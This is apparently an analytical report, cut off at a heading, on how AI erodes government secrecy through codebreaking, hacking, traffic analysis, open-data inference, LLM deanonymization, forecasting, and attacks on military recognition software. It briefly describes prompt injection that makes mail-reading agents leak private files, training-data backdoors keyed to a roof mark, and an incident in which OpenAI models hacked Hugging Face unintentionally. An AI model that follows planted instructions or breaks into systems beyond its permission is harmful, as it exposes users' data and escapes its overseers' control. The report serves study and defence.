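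Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove and which it would accept for now. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought, and that an ordinary computer could exploit this. But Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken, and that the government does not currently approve any of them for its most sensitive systems anyway. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The news site Axios reported on 6 December that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

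There is good public evidence that some encryption in use is weaker than cryptographers believed. So far, it does not show that anyone has read a diplomatic cable by exploiting these weaknesses.

### Why discoveries are hard to keep secret

GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography shows how a technological secret can lose its value without a leak. James Ellis at GCHQ had the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Two American academics published the idea in 1976, and a year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997, two decades after the secret had lost its value.

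Some methods of attacking ciphers stay secret for years. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of this kind, and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish it until about 1990.

A newly found weakness is much less likely to stay secret when there are more capable rivals. Suppose each rival laboratory has a 10% chance per year of finding it on its own. The secret then has a 59% chance of lasting five years with one rival (0.9^5), but only a 7% chance with five (0.9^25). This calculation treats the laboratories as independent, but they train similar models on the same published mathematics. If one model can find a weakness this year, others of similar ability can probably find it soon.

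The December case fits this worry, since two companies made their discoveries within months of each other. If they found the same weakness, a single laboratory held the secret only very briefly. If they found different ones, a government that hid the first could not count on its rivals missing the second. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew. Nobody without access to classified information can tell. If it did, it has lost a valuable secret to two private companies.

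The NSA has tried to slow further discoveries. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at its request, according to anonymous sources cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to demand a first look at any important findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to make these decisions. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and doubts it would work.

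Soghoian's argument is stronger, at least on whether a pause can keep the weaknesses secret. The three companies are among the most likely to rediscover them, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown that they would tell the US government what they found. A pause removes that early warning and doesn't slow laboratories in other countries, though it does reduce the risk that a working method leaks from an American company. Foreign codebreakers also now know from the warning itself that there is something to find, and they can read Valsorda's guess about where to look.

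### Messages stored for later

An opponent that can't read a message today can copy it, store it and wait for a way to break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA warned in its announcement that adversaries were already doing it. The US Army did the same during the Second World War, when it collected encrypted Soviet cables that it could not read. Its codebreakers began to read parts of some cables in 1946, because the Soviet centre that produced the single-use keys had printed some pages of them twice. The work continued until 1980 and helped expose Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic bomb designs to Moscow.

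The mathematician Michele Mosca put the danger into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change to a safer system, and *z* the years until an opponent can break the present one. Some messages are exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years. The ministry needs 3 years to change its systems, and its opponent will break the old encryption after 5. A cable sent today will be exposed for the last 20 of its 25 years. The last cable sent under the old system, in year 3, must stay secret until year 28, so it will be exposed for 23 years.

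Old cables are also at risk if the opponent kept copies. A cable sent 19 years ago must stay secret for six more years, but the encryption will be broken in five. In total, 23 years' worth of cables are exposed, and the ministry has already sent 20 years' worth. If it hurried and changed its systems in one year, it would protect only two years' worth.

Orders to a missile truck that moves every six hours are safe in this example, because *x* is close to zero and 3 is less than 5. But if AI brings the break forward to year 2, the ministry and the army will still be a year away from finishing the change to new encryption. During that year the opponent could read messages as they were sent, including orders that need to stay secret for only six hours.

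*z* is the hardest number to estimate because a rival that has broken a code will try to hide it. The December findings suggest that *z* is smaller than planners had assumed for some systems, but they don't show how much smaller. According to Soghoian, NIST wants cryptographers to reconsider how long the older methods will remain adequate, and plans to retire them sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce only their own *y*, and they have moved their changeover up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

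Broken signatures are dangerous mainly while they are still accepted. A forger who learns to imitate a ministry's signature in year 5 gains little if the ministry stopped accepting that kind of signature in year 3. This may be why President Trump's June order, as Matishak and Martin describe it, gives agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2031 to replace signatures. Until the old signatures are replaced, though, a forged order could do more damage than a stolen one. Pruet and colleagues list false messages, misperception and escalation among the risks of a breakthrough in codebreaking.

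### Stealing the text

Encryption protects a diplomatic cable in transit, but the sender and recipient must be able to read it. An intruder who controls either one's computer can read it too, however strong the encryption. AI can search software for flaws that let an intruder in, write convincing emails that trick staff into opening a malicious file, and run many such attempts at once.

Cheaper and better attacks on computers matter more when many computers hold a copy of the same message. Suppose 200 computers in embassies and ministries hold the same cable, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given month. The chance that at least one is compromised that month is about 18%. If better attacks raise the risk per computer to 1%, that chance rises to about 87%.

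In July 2026, models from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody at OpenAI had intended it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Since AI models can break into real systems even when nobody intends it, a spy agency can presumably get them to do so.

The warnings differ on timing. In NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, put the danger months rather than years away. More than 100 companies agreed in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them sell AI or security services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives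 a two-year horizon for AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure, and attributes the old weaknesses that AI can uncover to cheap technology.

None of these warnings concerns a stolen war plan, but a spy agency that had stolen one would keep quiet about it. The same tools help defenders find and repair flaws, so the advantage depends partly on who is quicker. A software company can repair its product in days, but a ministry with old equipment in a hundred embassies may take months to install the repair.

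### When officials use AI services

An official who asks a commercial chatbot to shorten a negotiating paper sends the paper to a company's computers. The company may keep a copy, its staff may be able to see it, and anyone who breaks into the official's account can read the conversation. Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots in 2023 after an engineer uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT.

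The questions staff ask an AI system can be revealing even if nobody uploads a document. Someone who saw defence ministry staff asking about tides, hospital beds and evacuation routes for the same stretch of coast could infer what they were planning without seeing the plan.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, add a further risk when they can access a mailbox or file store. An outsider can hide instructions in a document, and an agent that reads the document may follow them and send private material to the outsider.

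Governments can avoid some of this by running models on their own closed networks, which keeps the text away from the company. But if a model can search every cable in the ministry, one disloyal employee may be able to find in minutes information that used to be spread across dozens of files. The model therefore has to follow the same access limits as the person using it.

### Learning from who talks to whom

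Even a perfectly encrypted message usually shows where it came from, where it went, when, and roughly how long it was. Studying these details is called traffic analysis. Suppose a general staff normally sends 40 messages a night to a group of supply depots and one night sends 400. An observer may suspect that an operation is coming without reading any of them. Regular contact between two offices that officially never speak could also expose a back channel.

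Software can learn the normal pattern for many thousands of such links, more than human analysts could watch. It can also detect when several change together and identify a unit by its habits after it changes its call sign. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could help enemies find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

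False alarms limit what an observer can conclude from traffic analysis, because exercises, holidays and political scandals also change how much people talk. If the software wrongly flags 2% of ordinary nights, it will raise about 73 false alarms in ten years, a period that may contain only one real attack. Traffic analysis is therefore more useful to a government for deciding where to look than for inferring what an opponent has decided.

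### Calls that nobody had time to hear

Intelligence agencies have long collected far more than they could read. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic that seemed to say something would happen the next day, but its linguists didn't translate them until 12 September. A faster translation might not have prevented the 11 September attacks, because neither message named a place or a method. Still, the delay shows how a message could stay secret in practice after an agency had recorded it.

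That kind of protection is disappearing. An agency that records 100,000 three-minute telephone calls a day would need more than 800 linguists, each listening for six hours, to get through all 5,000 hours of recordings. If software transcribes and translates every call and picks out the most interesting 1%, nine linguists can check the resulting 50 hours. The agency can also search recordings from years ago for information about a person who seemed unimportant then.

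Translation and summarization software is likely to be least reliable on the most important messages, because people with something to hide use code words, hints and local slang. A fluent translation can make a vague remark read as a definite threat, and an analyst who acts on a summary without checking the original could mistake a joke for an order.

AI that can sift large volumes of text also makes stored encrypted traffic more valuable. An opponent that became able to decrypt 23 years of a foreign ministry's cables would once have needed a large team of translators to use them. With AI, it could search them within days for everything the ministry had written about its minimum terms on a disputed border.

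### How well the defences work

Post-quantum standards are the best available response to the December findings, and much of the switch to them is under way. Whitehouse said that the standards already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. A large share of ordinary traffic passes through browsers and services that update automatically, but a radio in an armoured vehicle may need new hardware. In the United States, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

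The new standards could also have flaws, so NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises organisations to make their cryptography easy to replace. Some systems also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), if AI was ever going to become good at codebreaking, the best time for it to happen was while the world was still choosing and installing new methods.

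Better encryption can't protect cables an opponent has already copied, or stop a thief who controls the sender's or recipient's computer. Isolating a network from the internet makes theft much harder, but attackers can still get in because people have to carry files in and out. In 2008, malicious software reached classified American military networks from an infected USB stick. Isolation also slows down work, so officials are tempted to move documents to more convenient machines.

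Neither measure hides who is talking to whom. A ministry can hide this by sending messages of equal length at fixed times, day and night, and filling the gaps with meaningless text. This works well between a few fixed offices, but it is expensive for a whole army and dangerous for a submarine, because any transmission may give away its position.

Couriers avoid electronic interception, and they can carry keys. If a key is truly random, as long as the message, and never used again, no advance in mathematics or computing can break the encryption. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 used keys of this kind, which each side delivered through its embassy. American codebreakers were able to read some Soviet wartime cables because the Soviet producer of such keys had printed some of them twice.

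A courier may take a day to deliver a message that a government needs in an hour, and an opponent can follow or bribe the courier. Osama bin Laden avoided the telephone and the internet for years, but the CIA found him by tracking his courier.

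## Working out plans and negotiating positions from open data

A government can protect every message it sends and still give away its plans, because preparing for a war or a negotiation changes things that outsiders can see. Before a war, for example, an army cancels leave and a hospital near the border orders more blood. Either fact may have an innocent explanation, but an opponent who combines them with a dozen others may work out the plan without stealing or decrypting anything.

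### How harmless facts add up

Intelligence officers and lawyers call this the mosaic problem. David Pozen (2005) traced its history in American secrecy law in a Yale Law Journal article. His definition, as quoted by the legal website Just Security, is that pieces of information that are of little use alone can "take on added significance" when combined. For example, a contract for field kitchens and a notice closing a country road are each of little use until an analyst notices that they concern the same village in the same week.

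The FBI had tested the idea by 1982 in Operation Mosaic, which looked at "seemingly innocuous information" released under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. The Bureau's director published an article about the test that year, according to a court opinion by Williams, a senior American appeals judge.

Hardly anyone disputes that facts can combine in this way. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the argument starts when a government uses the theory to justify withholding documents. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014) calls the underlying fear realistic but often abused, and reports that the CIA refuses to release any information about its contracts, even for unclassified programmes. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, since almost any fact might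 be the missing piece of something.

AI strengthens the agencies' side of this argument because it reduces the work of finding and comparing harmless facts, which used to protect most of them. Suppose a border region produces 20,000 public items a week, including local news, contracts, job notices and social media posts. At a minute each, reading them takes 333 hours, or nearly ten analysts working full time. Comparing them all would take far longer, since 20,000 items make almost 200 million pairs. Software can avoid most of those comparisons by extracting the names, places and dates from each item and comparing only items whose details overlap. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis in which Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues that AI can combine seemingly unrelated details from separate releases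 into something sensitive.

### What different traces can reveal

Troop movements are usually the clearest sign of a military plan, because an army can't invade without moving. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border. Google detects jams from drivers' phones, which here probably belonged to civilians stuck behind a military column or a roadblock. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had already seen a radar image of Russian armour near the road, so they recognised the jam as the likely start of an invasion before Vladimir Putin announced it. They needed both sources, because an accident could have caused the jam and the image did not show when the armour would move.

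Repeated movements can also reveal a routine, which helps an opponent predict the next movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that MizarVision, the Chinese company that published labelled pictures of American airfields, says on its website that it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups before the war with Iran. The company has an interest in making this claim, and nobody outside it appears to have checked it.

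Purchases and job notices give earlier but vaguer warning. Armies order bridging equipment and hospital tents months before they need them, and many have to advertise the contracts. Purchases and hiring can also reveal a negotiating position. A foreign ministry that hires fisheries lawyers before talks on a sea border shows that it expects a dispute over fishing rights. Customs figures may show that a country has bought a winter's worth of gas elsewhere before talks with its main supplier, which lets it hold out for longer.

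Phone location records are even more revealing. Companies sell them without the owners' names, but removing the names gives little protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of phone records. A minister makes far more than four public appearances, and anyone who can match them to a phone can see where else it has been, perhaps including the hotel where a foreign envoy was staying.

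Fitness apps have revealed military bases and travel plans. In January 2018 people noticed that a world map of exercise routes published by Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where almost all the users were foreign soldiers. In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde found that an American Secret Service agent had recorded a run from a San Francisco hotel in 2023, hours before President Biden arrived there for talks with Xi Jinping.

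A government that suddenly removes data from public view can give an opponent a clue about what it wants to keep secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

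Many people who would never discuss their work under their own names do so freely under pseudonyms. Identifying them used to take a skilled investigator hours, so few were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues, most of whom work at ETH Zurich, tested whether language models could do it cheaply.

Their method has three main steps. First, a model reads everything an account has posted and extracts details that could help identify the writer, such as a city, a former employer or a hobby. A search program then finds the people in a large pool whose details are most similar. Finally, a stronger model compares the leading candidates with the account and chooses one or none. The researchers also had models rate how likely each match was, so they could discard the weak ones.

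They measured success by precision, the share of the method's guesses that were right, and recall, the share of identifiable people it identified.

One test used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical technique found 0.1%, and the new method without its reasoning step found 4.4%.

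The other tests used Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. The researchers split each user's posts into two sets and used the method to match them up again. When both sets contained only opinions about films, it matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. The method worked better for people who had written more. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. When the researchers instead split users' comments by date, leaving a gap of a year, it matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

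An AI agent with ordinary web search, given edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users, correctly named 226 and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 per user. It did less well on transcripts of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of 33 scientists, it seems to have identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

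These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful official, because the people tested had once linked an account to a LinkedIn profile and so can't have cared much about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their recall. They argue that precision should fall less, because a method that can decline to guess when unsure shouldn't make wrong guesses more often about other people.

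The base-rate problem that affects searches of satellite images also applies here. Suppose a spy agency has a list of 100 officials and searches 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to them. If it finds 45 of the officials but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other accounts, it gets about 100 false matches, and only 31% of its matches are right. Accepting only the strongest matches would improve this. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a version of their method would still find at least 9% of people, with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match. The agency would then have about nine correct matches and one false one. At $4 an account, the search would cost $400,000, which is not much for a government.

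Soldiers are more exposed than officials because there are more of them. Suppose a brigade has 3,000 members, 5% of them write carelessly under pseudonyms, and an opponent can identify a third of those. The opponent then has 50 people to watch. If 30 of them stop posting in the same week, the opponent has learned something about the brigade, however careful the other members have been.

Identifying a person does not reveal a government's plans. But Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify important employees and decision makers, then build relationships with them online. That may be the bigger danger for governments, because knowing whom to approach, or whose computer to attack, is often the hardest part of stealing a secret.

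### How much three clues prove

An analyst who has collected clues still has to decide how much they prove. Suppose the odds that a neighbouring state is planning an attack this month start at 1 to 50, or about 2%. The analyst then learns that hospitals have ordered extra blood, the railways have cancelled freight trains and the army has stopped all leave. Each clue appears in half of the months when an attack is planned and in a tenth of other months, so it is five times as likely when an attack is planned.

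If the clues are independent, meaning that their innocent explanations have nothing to do with one another, the analyst can multiply the odds by five for each clue:

1/50 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/50 = 2.5

Odds of 2.5 to 1 amount to a probability of about 71%.

Now suppose one routine exercise explains the blood, the trains and the leave. The three clues always appear together, so after seeing one of them the analyst learns nothing from the other two. The odds rise fivefold only once, to 5/50, or 1 to 10, which makes the probability of an attack about 9%.

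AI makes it easier to make this mistake on a large scale. A system that found ten such clues and treated them as independent would put the odds at almost 200,000 to 1 in favor of an attack. If the same exercise explained all ten, the correct probability would still be 9%. AI can also help an analyst avoid the error by searching for a common cause, such as an announcement of the exercise, but someone has to think to ask for that search.

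The probability of an attack also depends on how many clues the analyst looked for. Suppose the analyst checked for six independent clues and found only three. Each missing clue is evidence against an attack, because a clue is absent in 50% of months when an attack is planned and in 90% of other months. Counting the three missing clues cuts the probability from 71% to about 30%. Software that searches for thousands of possible signs and reports only the alarming ones will omit this correction.

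In 1981 the Soviet KGB began an operation called RYaN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack from clues of this sort. Its officers in London had to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and watch for blood-donation drives. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Such an exercise can produce many warning signs at once, and historians still disagree about how much Able Archer alarmed Moscow.

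### Whether AI can reconstruct a closed meeting

Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might infer roughly what was said in a private meeting, which would go well beyond combining clues. They cite research that used statistical methods and AI to draw strong inferences about human behaviour, but give no example of a reconstructed meeting.

Ministers whose country is under blockade will discuss breaking the blockade, negotiating and waiting. An experienced diplomat could write down most of their arguments in advance, and a good language model probably could too. It is much harder to tell which argument won, when the government will act, or what it would settle for.

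Forecasting contests are an indirect test, and AI has improved at them very quickly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that may well be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in late August. AI systems finished first and second in that contest in September, according to the news agency AFP.

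The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Many AI systems probably beat them at questions that depend on looking up data, such as the future value of an economic statistic. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done since.

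These results show that AI is good at working out what public information implies, but they are much weaker evidence that it can uncover secrets. A typical question in Metaculus's spring round asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a figure that no government decides in secret. Dominus (2026) also pointed out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each question taken from a prediction market. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, none had reliably beaten that price by August. A system can therefore score very well by mostly repeating what bettors already believe.

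Some AI systems have reportedly done better than that. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months, a claim Alexander believed. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them, so Dominus's count of all the entries is better evidence. A government could still get better forecasts than either by giving a model purchased phone records and its own intelligence reports, which the public contests don't include.

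Intelligence agencies are also building models of particular leaders. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that let its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Research on ordinary people lends the idea some support. In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park of Stanford University had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then used a language model to simulate them. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

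A head of government is harder to simulate. Foreign intelligence agencies can't get a frank two-hour interview with a leader, and speeches show what the leader wants an audience to believe. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to start a war after days of argument with colleagues who want different things. A proper test would compare a model's simulation of a closed meeting with a record the model had never seen, but governments tend to keep such records secret for decades.

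### When insiders place bets

A market price can contain secret information if somebody who knows the secret is betting. American prosecutors say this happened before the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, a soldier who had been helping plan the raid since about 8 December 2025 opened an account on the betting site Polymarket around 26 December. The soldier allegedly placed about 13 bets on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, staking $33,034 in total for a profit of $409,881. The soldier has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier goes on trial over alleged $400,000 Maduro raid bets* (2026).

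Anyone in Caracas who relied on the market price would have had little warning. Prosecutors say the market gave these events a low probability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. The alleged profit is consistent with that. A bettor who staked about $33,000 and received about $443,000 paid roughly seven and a half cents per dollar of payout, so traders as a whole seem to have thought the bets would probably lose.

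The bets were more revealing than the price. The press reported the unusual wagers within days of the raid (Fortune, 2026), and Polymarket says it identified the user and alerted the authorities. But the reporters already knew about the raid. Before it, a new account with a large stake on Venezuela would have looked much like the account of a gambler with a hunch. AI could watch every account for bets of this kind, and an analyst could treat a suspicious one as one more clue. If such a bet were five times as likely when a raid was planned as when none was, it would raise the estimated chance of a raid from 2% to 9%. That might justify moving a president to another house, but it would not reveal the date.

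The raid surprised Beijing too, even though MizarVision claimed to have seen the build-up months earlier. Public data can reveal a government's preparations long before they reveal whether or when it will act.

### What a good forecast can't tell

Even an honest and accurate forecast can lead a government into a war. Suppose a state is bargaining over $100, as in Fearon's example, and values war at $30. It thinks the least its rival will accept is either $31 or $45. Offering $45 is safe and leaves the state with $55. Offering $31 leaves it with $69 if the rival accepts, but leads to war if the rival's minimum is $45. If both minimums are equally likely, the low offer is worth $49.50 on average, so the state offers $45. Now suppose AI finds good evidence that raises the probability of the lower figure to 80%. The low offer is then worth $61.20 on average, so the state makes it and accepts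 a one-in-five risk of war. More evidence would lower the risk again, but a state may never get enough of it about a secret that exists only in a few people's heads.

Sometimes an AI cannot uncover a government's plan because its leaders have not settled on one. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told advisers that the United States would certainly destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. An AI that had perfectly reconstructed the first meeting would have misled Moscow about what he would do. Fearon's general, who tosses a coin to choose the line of attack, is an extreme case of the same problem.

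People also act against their habits. Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Professional forecasters put the chance at 78%, partly because he had gone in the previous two years, while the bots put it at 20%. Musk didn't go. One bot had cited the lack of any public report that he planned to attend. That was sensible evidence about a celebrity at a football match, but it would be a poor reason to doubt that a surprise attack was coming, because the attacker tries to prevent such reports.

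A government that knows which clues its opponent is watching can also plant false ones. It can order blood for an attack it doesn't intend to launch, or spend $33,000 on a misleading bet.

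## Hiding, decoys and false data

Besides planting false clues, a force can make a search fail by moving before an attack arrives, stopping its transmissions, taking cover or surrounding itself with decoys. It can also try to fool the opponent's recognition software or feed that software bad data. Its government can ask satellite companies to stop selling pictures. AI can help with several of these, and some analysts expect it to help hiders more than searchers.

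### Moving, keeping silent and taking cover

Moving protects a force that leaves each place before an opponent can find and strike it, but it works badly if the crew has habits. Suppose a missile truck has ten hiding places. If the crew picks one at random each time, an attacker who has lost track of the truck has a 10% chance of guessing where it is. If the crew spends half its nights at the most comfortable site, an attacker who always guesses that site will be right half the time. Software that compares years of old sightings could find such a habit, so the crew would do better to choose sites by rolling dice. Even then, the truck has to travel on roads, where it is harder to conceal.

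Radio silence hides a force from satellites that locate transmitters, but other sensors can still find it. Torres and Gray (2024), in *Sailing through the spyglass*, describe how two companies combined radio-detecting and radar satellites in 2020 to find fishing boats near the Galápagos. The boats had switched off their identification signals before entering waters where they had no right to fish. Going silent can even single a ship out, because software can compare the ships in a radar image with those that are transmitting. Silence also makes it harder for scattered units to coordinate, and an air defence radar that stops transmitting can't detect incoming aircraft.

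Militaries can hide vehicles in tunnels, in hangars or under nets. Some Chinese companies sell camouflage meant to hide a vehicle from cameras, heat sensors and radar at once, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). But a vehicle usually has to come out to fight, and an opponent can watch the exit. A hangar also can't move, so an attacker can bomb it without knowing what is inside.

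### What decoys do to a search

At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side in a Chinese exercise used AI-assisted targeting to attack the other's artillery and seemed to destroy it. Many of the guns were decoys, and the attackers gave away their own positions by firing at them and lost more than half of their artillery units. Defense One reports that the winning commander had also used what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. One exercise is limited evidence about a real war, but it shows that decoys can expose an attacker's position as well as draw its fire.

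In the earlier example of 50 vehicles in an area of 1,000,000 tiles, a camera and a radar together confirmed about 45 of the vehicles and only one false alarm. If the army adds 200 decoys, each with an 80% chance of fooling the camera and a separate 80% chance of fooling the radar, the camera flags 160 decoys and the radar confirms 128 of them. The searcher then has 174 confirmed detections, of which only 45, or about 26%, are real.

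The decoys have not hidden any vehicles, so a searcher with enough missiles could fire at all 174 sites. If a missile costs $1 million and a decoy $50,000, the searcher would waste $128 million on missiles fired at decoys, compared with the $10 million the army spent on all of its decoys.

A third sensor would help. Suppose a heat sensor recognises 95% of the vehicles and mistakes only 20% of the decoys for vehicles, because most have no warm engine. About 43 vehicles and 26 decoys remain, so 62% of the detections are real vehicles. The army can then put heaters in the decoys. If 80% of them now fool the heat sensor too, the share of detections that are real vehicles falls back to about 30%.

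Watching for longer can also help a searcher tell real vehicles from decoys. Real vehicles drive off, refuel and have crews who come and go, while a cheap decoy sits still. Better decoys make this harder. One Chinese company advertises a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts.

This checking takes time, and the delay may be what the hider needs most. A decoy can succeed even if the opponent eventually recognises it. For example, a truck that moves every six hours is in danger from an opponent who needs four hours to get from an image to an attack. But if the opponent has to wait three more hours for another satellite before they can tell the truck from its decoys, the truck will have left.

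Decoys fail badly when they share a flaw. If all 200 decoys have wheels of slightly the wrong size, a searcher who notices this can discard them all at once. Software retrained to detect the flaw would then do so automatically.

Decoys and false data can also get civilians killed. On D-Day in 1944 the Allies dropped dummy parachutists across inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Corn (2026), a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, asks in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* who is responsible if AI-generated false signals lead an enemy to strike a place where civilians live. Corn thinks a side that takes control of an enemy weapon and steers it into civilians is to blame. Blaming a side that only misleads the enemy about where to aim is much harder to justify, partly because it could excuse the attacker from checking the target.

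### Fooling the recognition software

An attacker can fool a neural network by calculating which small changes to an image would most increase the network's error, then making those changes. Human analysts don't share this weakness. In one well-known example, software labeled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle because of the pattern on its shell.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested whether an army could hide equipment this way. The first tests used digital images of everyday objects, which a simple network labelled correctly 73% of the time. When the attacker knew everything about the network, its accuracy fell to 8%. Keeping the software secret helped the searcher very little in these tests, because accuracy still fell to 18% when the attacker knew neither how the network was built nor what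 data it had learned from.

An army usually can't edit an opponent's images, though, so it can only change what the camera sees. Zhang and colleagues printed patterns designed to confuse three recognition models, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In digital tests the patterns had cut detection almost to zero. In the drone footage they worked at some heights but not above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. To work at the distances from which military aircraft watch, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field. Even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would let the software recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds.

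The researchers also simulated radar images in which each vehicle carried a small metal reflector that shows up as a bright spot. The software's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the software on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56%. The bright spots could also draw attention to the vehicles.

Simple tricks sometimes fooled software more effectively than sophisticated ones. Software that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10%, a change that listeners didn't notice, reduced it to 32%. An agency that noticed the problem could fix it by training its software on recordings of varying quality.

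These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current software would perform. The problem of distance should last longer, because a pattern too small for the camera to record can't affect any model's output.

### Corrupted training data and floods of false reports

A hider can try to corrupt recognition software before anyone uses it. Altered examples slipped into the training data might teach a network that any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof is a lorry. The software would then pass ordinary tests and fail only when the mark appeared. Defense One mentions a 2024 study in which Chinese military researchers listed this method, known as a backdoor, among ways to attack an enemy's AI.

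Planting a backdoor usually requires access to the opponent's data, and the hider may never learn whether the opponent used the corrupted model. The opponent can guard against this by recording where its images came from and training a second model on a separate collection. A hider without access can still influence what the opponent's software learns by controlling what the opponent's satellites photograph. If an army displays only vehicles with false panels, the software learns to look for the panels.

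An army can flood social media with false reports without any access to the searcher's systems. Suppose people publish 100 true posts about its troop movements, and the army uses AI to publish 9,900 false ones. A filter that keeps 90% of the true posts and removes 95% of the false ones leaves 90 true posts and 495 false ones, so about 15% of what remains is true. The searcher may have to give up on social media and rely on its own sensors. This also hurts the army, because its allies and its own public read the same posts.

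Physical tricks can corrupt open data as well. In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. An army could use the same trick to imitate the jam that gave away the Russian invasion of Ukraine, though it wouldn't fool an observer who also had a radar image of the road.

### Geist's argument that AI favours hiders

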